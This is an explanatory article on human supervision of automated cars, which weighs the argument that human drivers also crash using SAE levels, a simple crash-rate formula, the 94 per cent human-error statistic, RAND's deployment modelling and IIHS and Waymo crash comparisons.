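# Human supervision of automated driving and the argument that human drivers also crash

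## What it means to supervise an automated car, and the argument that people crash too

Driving automation is equipment that does some or all of the work of driving for more than a moment at a time. The simplest kind keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and the most advanced carries passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Many cars now on sale fall between the two, steering and controlling their own speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. People disagree about how well anyone can do that job and whether it needs doing at all. After almost every publicised crash of an automated car, some people reply that human drivers crash too, and more often.

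### What each level asks of the person

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels. The scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, which revised it with the International Organization for Standardization in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels differ mainly in whether the person or the system steers, controls the speed, watches the road and responds to events on it, and takes charge when the automation fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for.

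| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times and correct the car at once when necessary |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Be ready to take over when the car asks |
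| 4, high automation | Does all the driving in set conditions, and gets itself to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

For the person in the seat, the big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), labels the lower levels "You are driving", which applies "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This is because a Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on a road, so a person has to handle the rest.

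General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. The robotaxis of Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, are Level 4. Both classifications appear in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Level 3 cars are very rare, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The human's role is also set by the design, even if the person doesn't perform it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the person on standby. The level therefore doesn't show whether people actually do what the design requires of them, which is an empirical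 question.

### Four jobs for a person

"Human oversight" of an automated car can mean any of four jobs, and they differ most in who has to notice the problem.

The *supervising driver* of a Level 2 car has to notice the system's failures unaided. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the system's performance, responding to its mistakes and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. For example, if the car is following another vehicle round a bend and fails to keep its distance, the supervising driver has to see the gap closing and brake. The system may give no warning, in which case the failure is called a silent failure.

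A *driver on standby* in a Level 3 car has an easier job, because they need not watch the road but only respond to a takeover request, the car's signal that somebody must take control. SAE International compares this to a telephone, which a person can hear ringing without having monitored it. The standby driver should also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side, but need not react to a less obvious one, such as the glass dropping out of a wing mirror. The design assumes that the car will issue the request early enough for the driver to take over. How early that must be depends on how fast people can put down what they are doing and work out what is happening around them.

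The *paid safety operator* rides in a test car, often one that its makers intend for driverless use. Under SAE International's rules, the system keeps its Level 4 label during testing because the label depends on the design. But the operator watches the road and intervenes, as a supervising driver does. Lex Fridman, then a researcher at MIT, made this point when he interviewed Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling such test cars "really level two systems" with a different design philosophy (Fridman, 2019, *Elon Musk*). Unlike a private owner on the way home from work, however, the operator does this as a job, for an employer who can set shifts and check performance.

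A *remote assistant* works away from the car and helps when a driverless car meets a situation it cannot handle. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car that it can drive over it. The car still does the driving. Someone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver rather than a remote assistant, and a system that relies on a remote person to take over when it fails counts as Level 3 at most. Remote assistance gets a stuck car moving again, but it does not protect against a car that misjudges a situation and keeps driving, because such a car does not request help.

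### Three claims inside one reply

"People crash too" can support at least three conclusions. Supporters of each often cite the same statistics, which makes it easy to shift from one conclusion to another.

**One argument for deploying automated cars is that people crash too, so a machine need not be perfect to be worth using.** The argument starts with the number of traffic deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported 39,254 deaths for 2024 and estimated 36,640 for 2025 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. It estimated 16,750 for the first half of 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

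That is about a hundred people a day, even in a year with one of the lowest death rates on record. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who treats crash victims, compared it to losing a planeload of people every day and said, "If this was a disease, we would have declared war." Researchers sometimes stop a medical trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. Slotkin argued in an op-ed for *The New York Times* that driverless cars have reached that point.

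Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since organised an open letter in which doctors and nurses ask governments to clear unwarranted barriers to automated vehicles. The safety data behind the letter came from Waymo, whose employees wrote the study. Slotkin told Axios that neither organiser has a financial interest in any company making such vehicles. The signatories also call for standard federal reporting so that others can compare the companies.

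The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, set Slotkin's op-ed beside a medical counterargument from a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who finds it odd that road trials continue after deaths that would have halted a drug trial. The co-author adds that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. This seems weak as an argument about counting deaths, since the people who oversee drug trials do compare deaths among treated and untreated patients. It is stronger as an argument about consent, because pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

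The deployment claim looks right in principle. If a machine kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces, its remaining crashes are a poor reason to ban it. However, the doctors' evidence comes from cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It is relevant to whether those cars should be allowed, but it doesn't show whether a different car, built to need a supervisor, could do without one.

The no-supervisor claim is that people crash, so requiring a person to supervise adds little. Musk made the best-known case for this in his 2019 conversation with Fridman. He said of human driving that "it's pretty crazy letting people drive a two-ton death machine manually". He argued that if a system is many times safer than a person, adding a person has a limited effect on safety, and the effect "could be negative". He compared the supervising driver to the operators who once ran elevators with a lever.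 Nobody today would feel safer if a stranger could stop the elevator between floors.

A human supervisor prevents some crashes but can cause others by grabbing the wheel when the car was about to do the right thing. As the car improves, there are fewer crashes left to prevent, but the mistaken grabs may not become rarer. If they don't, the supervisor will eventually cause more crashes than they prevent.

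People who repeat Musk's argument tend to leave out a condition he attached to it. He said that monitoring the driver makes sense for a system "at or below a human level of reliability". He suggested that a car might have to be 200 or 300 per cent safer than a person before regulators let people stop watching it, and that someone would also have to show that the person's monitoring made no material difference. Crashes per mile, the measure Musk proposed, can show that a car is safer than a person, but working out what the supervisor contributes requires knowing how the same car would perform unsupervised.

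The elevator comparison also has a problem, because an elevator runs in a closed shaft. SAE International notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run without drivers for decades because so little can get in their way, and that open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather are much harder. Musk said he would be "shocked" if, by the end of 2020, human intervention did not make his cars less safe. Tesla still requires owners to supervise the system it sells them. The argument depends on how good the car is, so the missed date does not refute it. But the missed date does show how easily someone can believe too early that a car is good enough.

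**The supervised-car claim is that an automated car with a person watching already crashes less than a car driven by a person alone.** Tesla makes this claim about the system it sells to owners. On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it promises that the system "keeps you safer" and reports fewer collisions with it than without it. Tesla prefers to compare these cars with Teslas that people drive by hand, because both groups come from the same fleet and the same equipment records their crashes. In a note on its methods, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". Phil Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, disputes that the figures support the claim.

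Tesla's view that its system improves safety has some support from RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. RDW examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and public roads before approving it, and stated that correct use "makes a positive contribution to road safety". That statement doesn't establish how many drivers use the system correctly. RDW added that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible, and it has since approved a new name for the system, Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, challenged RDW's safety statement in a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026).

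If supervised automated cars are safer, as claimed, that is a reason to let people use them, but not a reason to remove the supervisor. The crash record reflects the car and the person together, and the person may have prevented some crashes. A good supervised record therefore doesn't by itself show that supervision is pointless. Tesla tells owners "Do not become complacent" on the same page that advertises the safety gain.

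### Why a driver's record may not predict a supervisor's

The main objection to the reply that people crash too is that driving a car and watching a car drive itself are different tasks. How often people crash when they drive does not measure how well they would catch a machine's mistakes.

When a lorry is stationary in the lane ahead, someone driving by hand sees it and brakes. A supervising driver who sees it must also judge whether the car has detected it. The car usually has, so it is natural to wait and find out, but at 65 miles an hour the car travels about 29 metres in each second of waiting. The lorry may also be harder to notice when supervising. Drivers who look away while steering by hand soon feel the car drift. A car that steers well gives no such reminder, so a supervising driver may look away again for longer.

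In The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who has studied automation since the 1980s, says automation's effect on attention is "like giving people a sedative". Researchers use the term automation complacency for when people monitor a system less closely than the task requires, typically because it has been reliable. In Scientific American's *Are Autonomous Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?*, the human-factors researcher Peter Hancock warns that replacing people with automation is more than "a one-for-one swap", since the people who remain have a new job.

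The objection does not show how good supervisors are. A mediocre driver may make an excellent supervisor, with spare attention for hazards that a busy driver would miss. The useful measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous automation failures in which the supervisor does not act in time. It cannot be read from a driver's own crash record.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the dispute. The records of driverless cars can show how often they crash with nobody supervising, but a fair comparison with human drivers requires the crash rate of people driving in comparable conditions. Psychologists test whether attention lasts by having people monitor a dependable system in a laboratory and then making it fail. In simulators and on test tracks, researchers can stage the same emergency for every participant, with or without a warning, and time how long each person takes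 to take over. Cameras in privately owned cars can record what drivers do with their eyes and hands over months of ordinary use, though dangerous failures may be too rare in ordinary use to test drivers often.

Crash records of supervised cars show how well the driver and the automation perform together, but the records alone cannot show how much each contributes. Investigations of individual crashes can reconstruct, sometimes second by second, how the automation failed and why the driver didn't catch the failure in time. They cannot show how often this happens, because investigators rarely examine failures that the driver did catch.

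## What a comparison of crash rates can and cannot show about supervision

The three claims inside "people crash too" compare different pairs of crash rates, and a short formula helps to keep them apart. Let *h* be how often people crash when they drive by themselves, and let *f* be how often the automated car would crash if nobody ever intervened, both per million miles. With a supervisor on board, the share of those crashes that still happen is the miss rate, *m*. The supervisor's wrong interventions add further crashes at a rate *c*. The car and its supervisor together then crash at the rate

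*s* = *f* × *m* + *c*

The formula is crude because it gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death and uses one miss rate for every kind of failure. People may catch a slow drift out of the lane far more often than a sudden swerve. The formula is still good enough to show which figures are relevant to supervision.

### One record, two very different cars

The values here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose that people crash twice per million miles (*h* = 2) and that supervisors never cause a crash (*c* = 0). A manufacturer announces that its supervised cars crash 0.5 times per million miles, a quarter of the human rate. At least two quite different cars could have produced that record.

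| Car | Crashes alone (*f*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Crashes with a supervisor (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad car, good supervisors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good car, poor supervisors | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bad car drives much worse than a person, but its record looks excellent because its supervisors catch nine failures in ten. Without them, its crash rate would be ten times as high. The good car's crash rate would only double without supervisors, and would still be half the human rate. Nobody can tell from *s* and *h* alone which car is which.

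Real test programmes have the same problem. Goodall notes in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021) that automated cars being tested in California had crashed less often than the general public, but they had trained safety operators on board. Between September 2014 and November 2018, those operators made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles, or one every 23 miles.

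Most of the takeovers probably prevented nothing worse than an awkward stop, but the comparison depends heavily on how many prevented a crash. Human drivers have about 20 crashes per million miles, counting even the slightest bumps. If just one takeover in 2,000 averted a crash, the cars by themselves would have crashed more often than people.

Google reported that test drivers in its self-driving cars had to step in to avoid 11 crashes on California roads, according to Stanford CIS's *Google says its futuristic self-driving cars needed some old-fashioned human intervention*. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina who follows the industry, called that rate "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial". Crash records would not include these 11 incidents because the drivers prevented the crashes.

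The direct way to measure *f* is to run the cars without a human supervisor, as Waymo has done. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, estimate that Waymo's driverless cars have a rate of police-reportable crashes 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. This gives *f* for Waymo's cars only, and is no guide to *f* for another company's cars with different sensors and software.

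### When the car improves and the record doesn't

The value of *m* may change as the car improves, so an improvement in the car may not lead to fewer crashes. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a maturing system gets harder to supervise. Laboratory experiments also give some reason to expect people to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The example below again uses invented numbers and *c* = 0 to show how this could affect the record of a car that its makers keep improving.

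| Stage | Crashes alone (*f*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Crashes with a supervisor (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Late | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The crash rate under supervision is the same in the late stage as in the early one, because the car fails a tenth as often but the supervisors miss ten times as large a share of its failures. The middle stage is more dangerous. The car fails less than half as often as it did at first, but the supervisors miss five times as large a share of the failures, and the car and supervisor together crash as often as a person driving alone.

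Whether real cars go through such a bad stretch depends on how fast *m* rises. If *m* rises proportionally more slowly than *f* falls, every improvement to the car still helps. We can't determine from the formula whether this happens, but it shows why a company shouldn't relax its checks on supervisors just because the car now needs them less often.

### What each claim has to compare

The case for deploying a driverless car rests on its crash rate, *f*, being lower than that of a person driving alone, *h*. Tesla's claim that a supervised car crashes less often than a person driving alone compares the supervised car's rate, *s*, with *h*. Anyone who says that the supervisor adds little has to compare *s* with *f*. The human crash rate is not part of that comparison, and it can't be used to work out *m*, the share of the car's crashes that the supervisor fails to prevent. The supervisor reduces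 crashes as long as those they prevent, *f* × (1 − *m*), outnumber those they add, *c*.

Even a poor supervisor is better than none if they rarely do harm. Suppose *f* is 2 and the supervisor misses nine failures in ten. If *c* is zero, the crash rate falls from 2 to 1.8. If the same supervisor adds 0.3 crashes per million miles, the rate is 2.1, and the car would be safer without the supervisor.

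The blog post *Safety Drivers for Robocars* defends imperfect supervision in test cars by noting that teenagers also learn on public roads, at first with an adult beside them. It concedes that testing puts the public at risk and asks how much risk is tolerable. The comparison is fair but limited, because the adult knows that a beginner will make mistakes and so has good reason to keep watching.

Musk's elevator comparison describes what happens when *f* gets very small. A supervisor who misses half of the failures and adds 0.1 crashes per million miles prevents more crashes than they cause as long as the car's own rate is above 0.2 per million miles. Below that rate, they cause more than they prevent. This break-even point depends on *m* and *c*, not on how often human drivers crash.

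A supervisor can also prevent too few crashes to justify the supervision. If *f* is 0.2, *m* is 0.5 and *c* is zero, a supervisor prevents one crash every ten million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that takes about 333,000 hours of watching, or some 170 years of full-time work. A robotaxi company has to pay wages for those hours. A private owner would be in the car anyway, but has to watch the road instead of reading or napping. Most people would give up supervision well before *s* and *f* were equal.

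A low *f* does not by itself justify removing the supervisor, but it can if *m* is high, *c* is large relative to *f*, or supervision isn't worth its cost.

The human crash rate can still matter because a supervision requirement may affect how many people use automated cars. If the law requires a supervisor, robotaxis may be too expensive to run, and people who would have ridden in them will drive themselves. Suppose that with supervision people travel 20 per cent of their miles in the good car from the first table, at 0.5 crashes per million miles, and drive the rest themselves, at 2. The average is 1.7. If dropping the requirement raises the car's share to 60 per cent, at its unsupervised rate of 1, the overall average falls to 1.4 even though the car's own crash rate has doubled.

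This is probably the best argument against supervision based on "people crash too". It holds only if the unsupervised car crashes less often than human drivers, since wider use of a worse car would cause more crashes, and if the extra users would otherwise have driven.

### Where the 94 per cent figure comes from

People who make this argument often cite a second statistic, that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. If that were right, replacing human drivers would seem to prevent nearly all crashes, and having a human supervise the automation would seem to bring back the main cause of them.

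The number comes from a survey of more than 5,000 crashes. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio from July 2005 to December 2007 so they could reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the vehicles and the road. The survey covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that drew an ambulance crew and left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow.

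Researchers normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, meaning the immediate reason for whatever made the crash imminent. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) attributes the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, with the rest unknown. The memo warns against treating a critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of blame. It is often just the last in a chain of failures, and that last failure is usually the driver's.

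In one of the survey's examples, a woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan in the rain, on a curve where the road narrowed from four lanes to three and began to climb. When she changed down and accelerated, the back of the truck slid and she hit the barrier, then the minivan. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but coded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions". Better tyres or a lower speed might have prevented the crash.

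The researchers sometimes assigned the critical reason to something other than the driver. When another woman drove through a junction because leaves and branches had completely covered the stop sign, they assigned it to the sign. But they inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could see a bald tyre but would have missed many internal faults. The 2 per cent for vehicles may therefore be too low.

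Similar figures are much older than this survey. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, traced them to an American study from 1979, which found that human error was a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 per cent of crashes, and a British study from 1980, which put the share at 95 per cent. Several NHTSA officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided the word "cause" when they discussed the critical reason.

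Politicians described the survey's findings less carefully. Popular Science quotes Elaine Chao, then the US transport secretary, writing in a policy document on automated driving that human error was "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes". The survey also included non-fatal crashes.

In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (the US agency that investigates transport disasters), said NHTSA should stop using the figure. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that it was then on NHTSA's website, in a passage about the safety potential of automated vehicles. NHTSA removed it within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Homendy told Streetsblog that developers had been using the figure to argue that their cars would simply fix human error.

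Even if the 94 per cent figure were accurate, it would not be the share of crashes that automation prevents. A machine prevents a human error only if it does better in the same situation, and it may make errors that no person would. Smith writes that automation "shifts some error from driver to designer". Goodall adds that crashes could fall by 94 per cent only if people stopped driving altogether, because human drivers would otherwise keep hitting automated cars.

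The figure is a share of crashes, so it also doesn't measure how often people get things right. The survey did not count the times when a driver saw the hazard and braked. Where people do nearly all the driving, they will make nearly all the driving errors, however often they crash.

The breakdown behind the total is more relevant to supervision. Of the crashes that the researchers coded to drivers, 41 per cent involved a recognition error such as inattention, distraction or failing to look properly. A supervisor's job is mostly to notice things, so anyone who takes the survey as evidence that people are very bad drivers should also worry about how well they will do when they only have to watch. However, that worry is about *m*, which a survey of crashes cannot measure.

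### The estimate of one-third

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how researchers used the same survey to study what automation would prevent. They read the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' contributions into five types: failures to perceive a hazard, wrong predictions about other road users, bad plans such as speeding or following too closely, poor execution such as oversteering, and incapacity from drink, drugs, illness or sleep.

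They then imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself, sees better than a person and is never drunk or drowsy, but otherwise takes the same risks as people do. Such vehicles would prevent about a third of the crashes, made up of the 23 per cent that came only from failures of perception and another 10 per cent that involved an incapacitated driver.

The assumptions that the automated car's sensors work perfectly, that it never malfunctions and that no human drivers are left to hit it all favour the car. The assumption that it drives like a person works against it, but a developer can reply that nobody has to build a car that speeds or tailgates. Bad planning contributed to about 40 per cent of the crashes in the sample, so a law-abiding car could avoid many more than a third.

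IIHS accepts this and concludes that designers will have to put safety ahead of what passengers want, including how quickly they want to arrive. Some news coverage made a stronger claim than IIHS had. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the remaining crashes came from mistakes that self-driving systems are not equipped to handle any better than people are.

The one-third reduction is best understood as what better eyesight and permanent sobriety would achieve alone. Teoh and colleagues, also at IIHS, later found a reduction about twice as large for Waymo. The two figures measure different things, since the first is a share of all crashes in a hypothetical future and the second is a rate for particular cars among human drivers. Still, a gap of that size would be hard to explain if Waymo's cars took the same risks as people.

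### Which human to compare with

Crash rates vary so much among human drivers that the choice of which drivers to compare against can decide the result. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a comparison between a new automated car on empty city streets in good weather and the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car, also drives in snow and twilight, and is occasionally drunk. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five.

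Differences in the age of cars can also distort the comparison. Suppose every automated car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars lack it. The automated cars could crash 10 per cent less often than the average car even if switching on the automation made each of them more dangerous, because the braking would prevent more crashes than the automation caused. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, and it is a good reason to compare automated driving with people driving the same model by hand.

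The comparison also depends on which drivers the car is compared with. Goodall points out that a car that only matches the average has a crash rate somewhere between those of drunk and sober drivers. To find a better standard, Goodall used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 people over three years and 30 million miles of ordinary driving. The cameras captured uneventful moments as well as crashes, so Goodall could work out how much of the time people were driving well.

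Goodall calculates that people were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in 18.7 per cent of their driving, and that this driving produced 12.3 per cent of the crashes. Their crash rate when driving this way was therefore about two-thirds of the average. Counting bumps that did no damage, the average driver had 20.2 crashes per million miles, and Goodall estimates 13.5 for this "model" driver.

Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Sobriety alone lowered the rate only from 20.2 to 20.1 crashes per million miles, though alcohol plays a far bigger part in deaths than in minor crashes. Attentive driving lowered it to 13.5. Drivers with a child in the back seat had the lowest rate, at 6.7. A car that crashed 16 times per million miles would crash less often than the average driver, but more often than an attentive one and much more often than one with a child in the back seat.

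The UK has set a higher standard than the average driver. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nobody publishes a crash rate for such drivers. The phrase describes how a person behaves, and it resembles the one British courts use to decide whether someone drove carelessly.

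The draft principles follow the same approach. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by ITS UK, an industry association that supports the draft, lists among the draft's subjects obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. An assessor can judge a car on each of these one situation at a time.

Automated cars can do well when judged by crash rate and still fail the standard of a careful driver. In one of Koopman and Widen's invented cases, automated cars cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolls through a stop sign. No competent driver should do that, and the cars' makers could presumably fix it.

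Members of the public seem to want automated cars to be safer than either standard requires. Goodall reviews a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in which half would accept a death rate of 0.20 per 100 million miles for human drivers but only 0.028 for automated cars, 86 per cent lower. In another survey of 504 people, 81 per cent rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most wanted an automated car to be about as safe as the best few per cent of drivers.

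Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames people's tendency to overrate their own driving for a double standard that leads to deaths. The argument has some merit, since the 81 per cent of people who place themselves in the better half of drivers cannot all be right. But some of them are, and an attentive driver has good reason to want an automated car to drive better than the average human.

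A stricter human standard makes it harder for a car to qualify, with or without a supervisor. It doesn't change what the supervisor contributes.

### Deploying as soon as the car beats the average

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, gave the best-known argument for setting a low safety bar for automated cars. They modelled US road deaths across 500 possible futures, varying how fast people buy automated cars, how fast those cars improve and how much safer ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures in detail.

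In one scenario, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They improve with the miles they drive, are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more and adopt them faster, but the cars have saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

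Kalra thought the right threshold for approving automated cars was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. If regulators approved them too early, a public backlash after a bad crash could stop the whole industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was a co-founder and the president of Nuro, which develops automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

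The case for an early launch depends heavily on the assumption that cars need wide use in order to improve. In the early-launch scenario, cars are nearly perfect five years before regulators in the cautious scenario let anyone buy one. Later experience suggests that improvement depends less on wide use. By the time of Slotkin's essay, Waymo's cars had covered a little over 220 million miles, less than Americans together drive in an average hour, and they already crashed far less often than human drivers. This weakens the argument that the public must accept barely adequate cars in order to get good ones, though a faster start might still have saved lives.

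A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a car was 10 per cent safer. Koopman and Widen give the American death rate as about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, the cars would have to drive roughly 25 billion miles before anyone could distinguish 10 per cent fewer deaths from luck, and the manufacturer would have changed the software many times by then. Injuries and minor crashes are more common, so a regulator could compare them sooner, but they may not predict deaths accurately. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for establishing that a car had reached a given level of safety.

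#### New kinds of failure

Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, but if thousands of cars run the same software, one bad update or unfamiliar situation can affect them all at once. A crash rate averaged over months without such a failure gives little warning of one. Koopman and Widen named a large power cut as one possible trigger.

In December 2025, a fire at a substation blacked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes sent requests to a remote team to confirm that they could proceed. The requests came in faster than the team could answer them, and cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Nobody was hurt, no Waymo crashed, and the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark junctions.

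Slotkin tells the story to show how the public overreacts to machines, and that seems right as far as injuries go. The story also shows that human help can run out when every car needs it at once, because the team was large enough for an ordinary Saturday but too small for that one.

A stalled car can do harm that crash rates don't count, for instance by blocking an ambulance. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes a department statement that calls a vehicle unable to deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

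Regulators are now writing rules about conduct and engineering as well as counting crashes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is drafting requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN body adopted the first global rules, which require testing, audits of how manufacturers manage safety, and continuous monitoring.

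#### Who bears the risk

An average can also improve while some people become worse off. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives on balance but puts pedestrians, who gain nothing from the ride, at greater risk. A European Commission report on ethics recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls.

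This is a reason to compare injury rates separately for each group of road users. Waymo's own figures, which Slotkin cites, also show fewer injuries among pedestrians and cyclists than with human drivers.

The passengers may be worse off as well. By Goodall's figures, an attentive, sober and cautious driver has a third fewer crashes than average. If that person switches to a car that is 10 per cent safer than average, they will crash about 35 per cent more often than before, while a habitually distracted driver who makes the same switch will crash much less often. Kalra and Groves's argument is strongest if the worst drivers switch first, which is not guaranteed.

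RAND's comparison of two futures also omits a middle option, which is to put the cars on the road early and have a person supervise them. In 2017 that looked too slow, because only small fleets with paid safety operators were collecting miles. Manufacturers have since sold supervised automation to ordinary drivers, so a company can now gather experience on public roads without removing the supervisor. Other road users then rely on those drivers to catch the mistakes the car is supposed to learn from.

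## Crash records of driverless cars set against human drivers

The best evidence for the argument that human drivers also crash comes from Waymo. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026. Both Waymo and IIHS find that *f*, the crash rate of these cars without a supervisor, is far below the human rate.

### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

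Teoh and colleagues at IIHS had to do a lot of sorting to arrive at their figure of 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated cars, and until June 2025 the requirement covered almost any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers don't report such scrapes to the police. They leave about half of all crashes unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone.

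The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because a company and its contractor might both report the same crash, so the reports covered only 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. The researchers dropped those and two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

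The researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous company's name on it. Two of the three had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 more possibly reportable, and kept both groups, which were 22 per cent of the 736. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat.

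The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas. Both sides of the comparison leave out freeways.

| City | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
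| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means almost nothing because the numbers are so small. The cars had two crashes, and at the human rate they would have had 1.9 over that distance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

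In San Francisco, Waymo's cars kept roughly to the city itself, but IIHS compared them with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used San Francisco County alone and put the human rate at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, more than twice IIHS's figure. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73 per cent lower than that. The two studies give similar human crash rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles, so IIHS's 35 per cent reduction probably understates how well the cars did in San Francisco.

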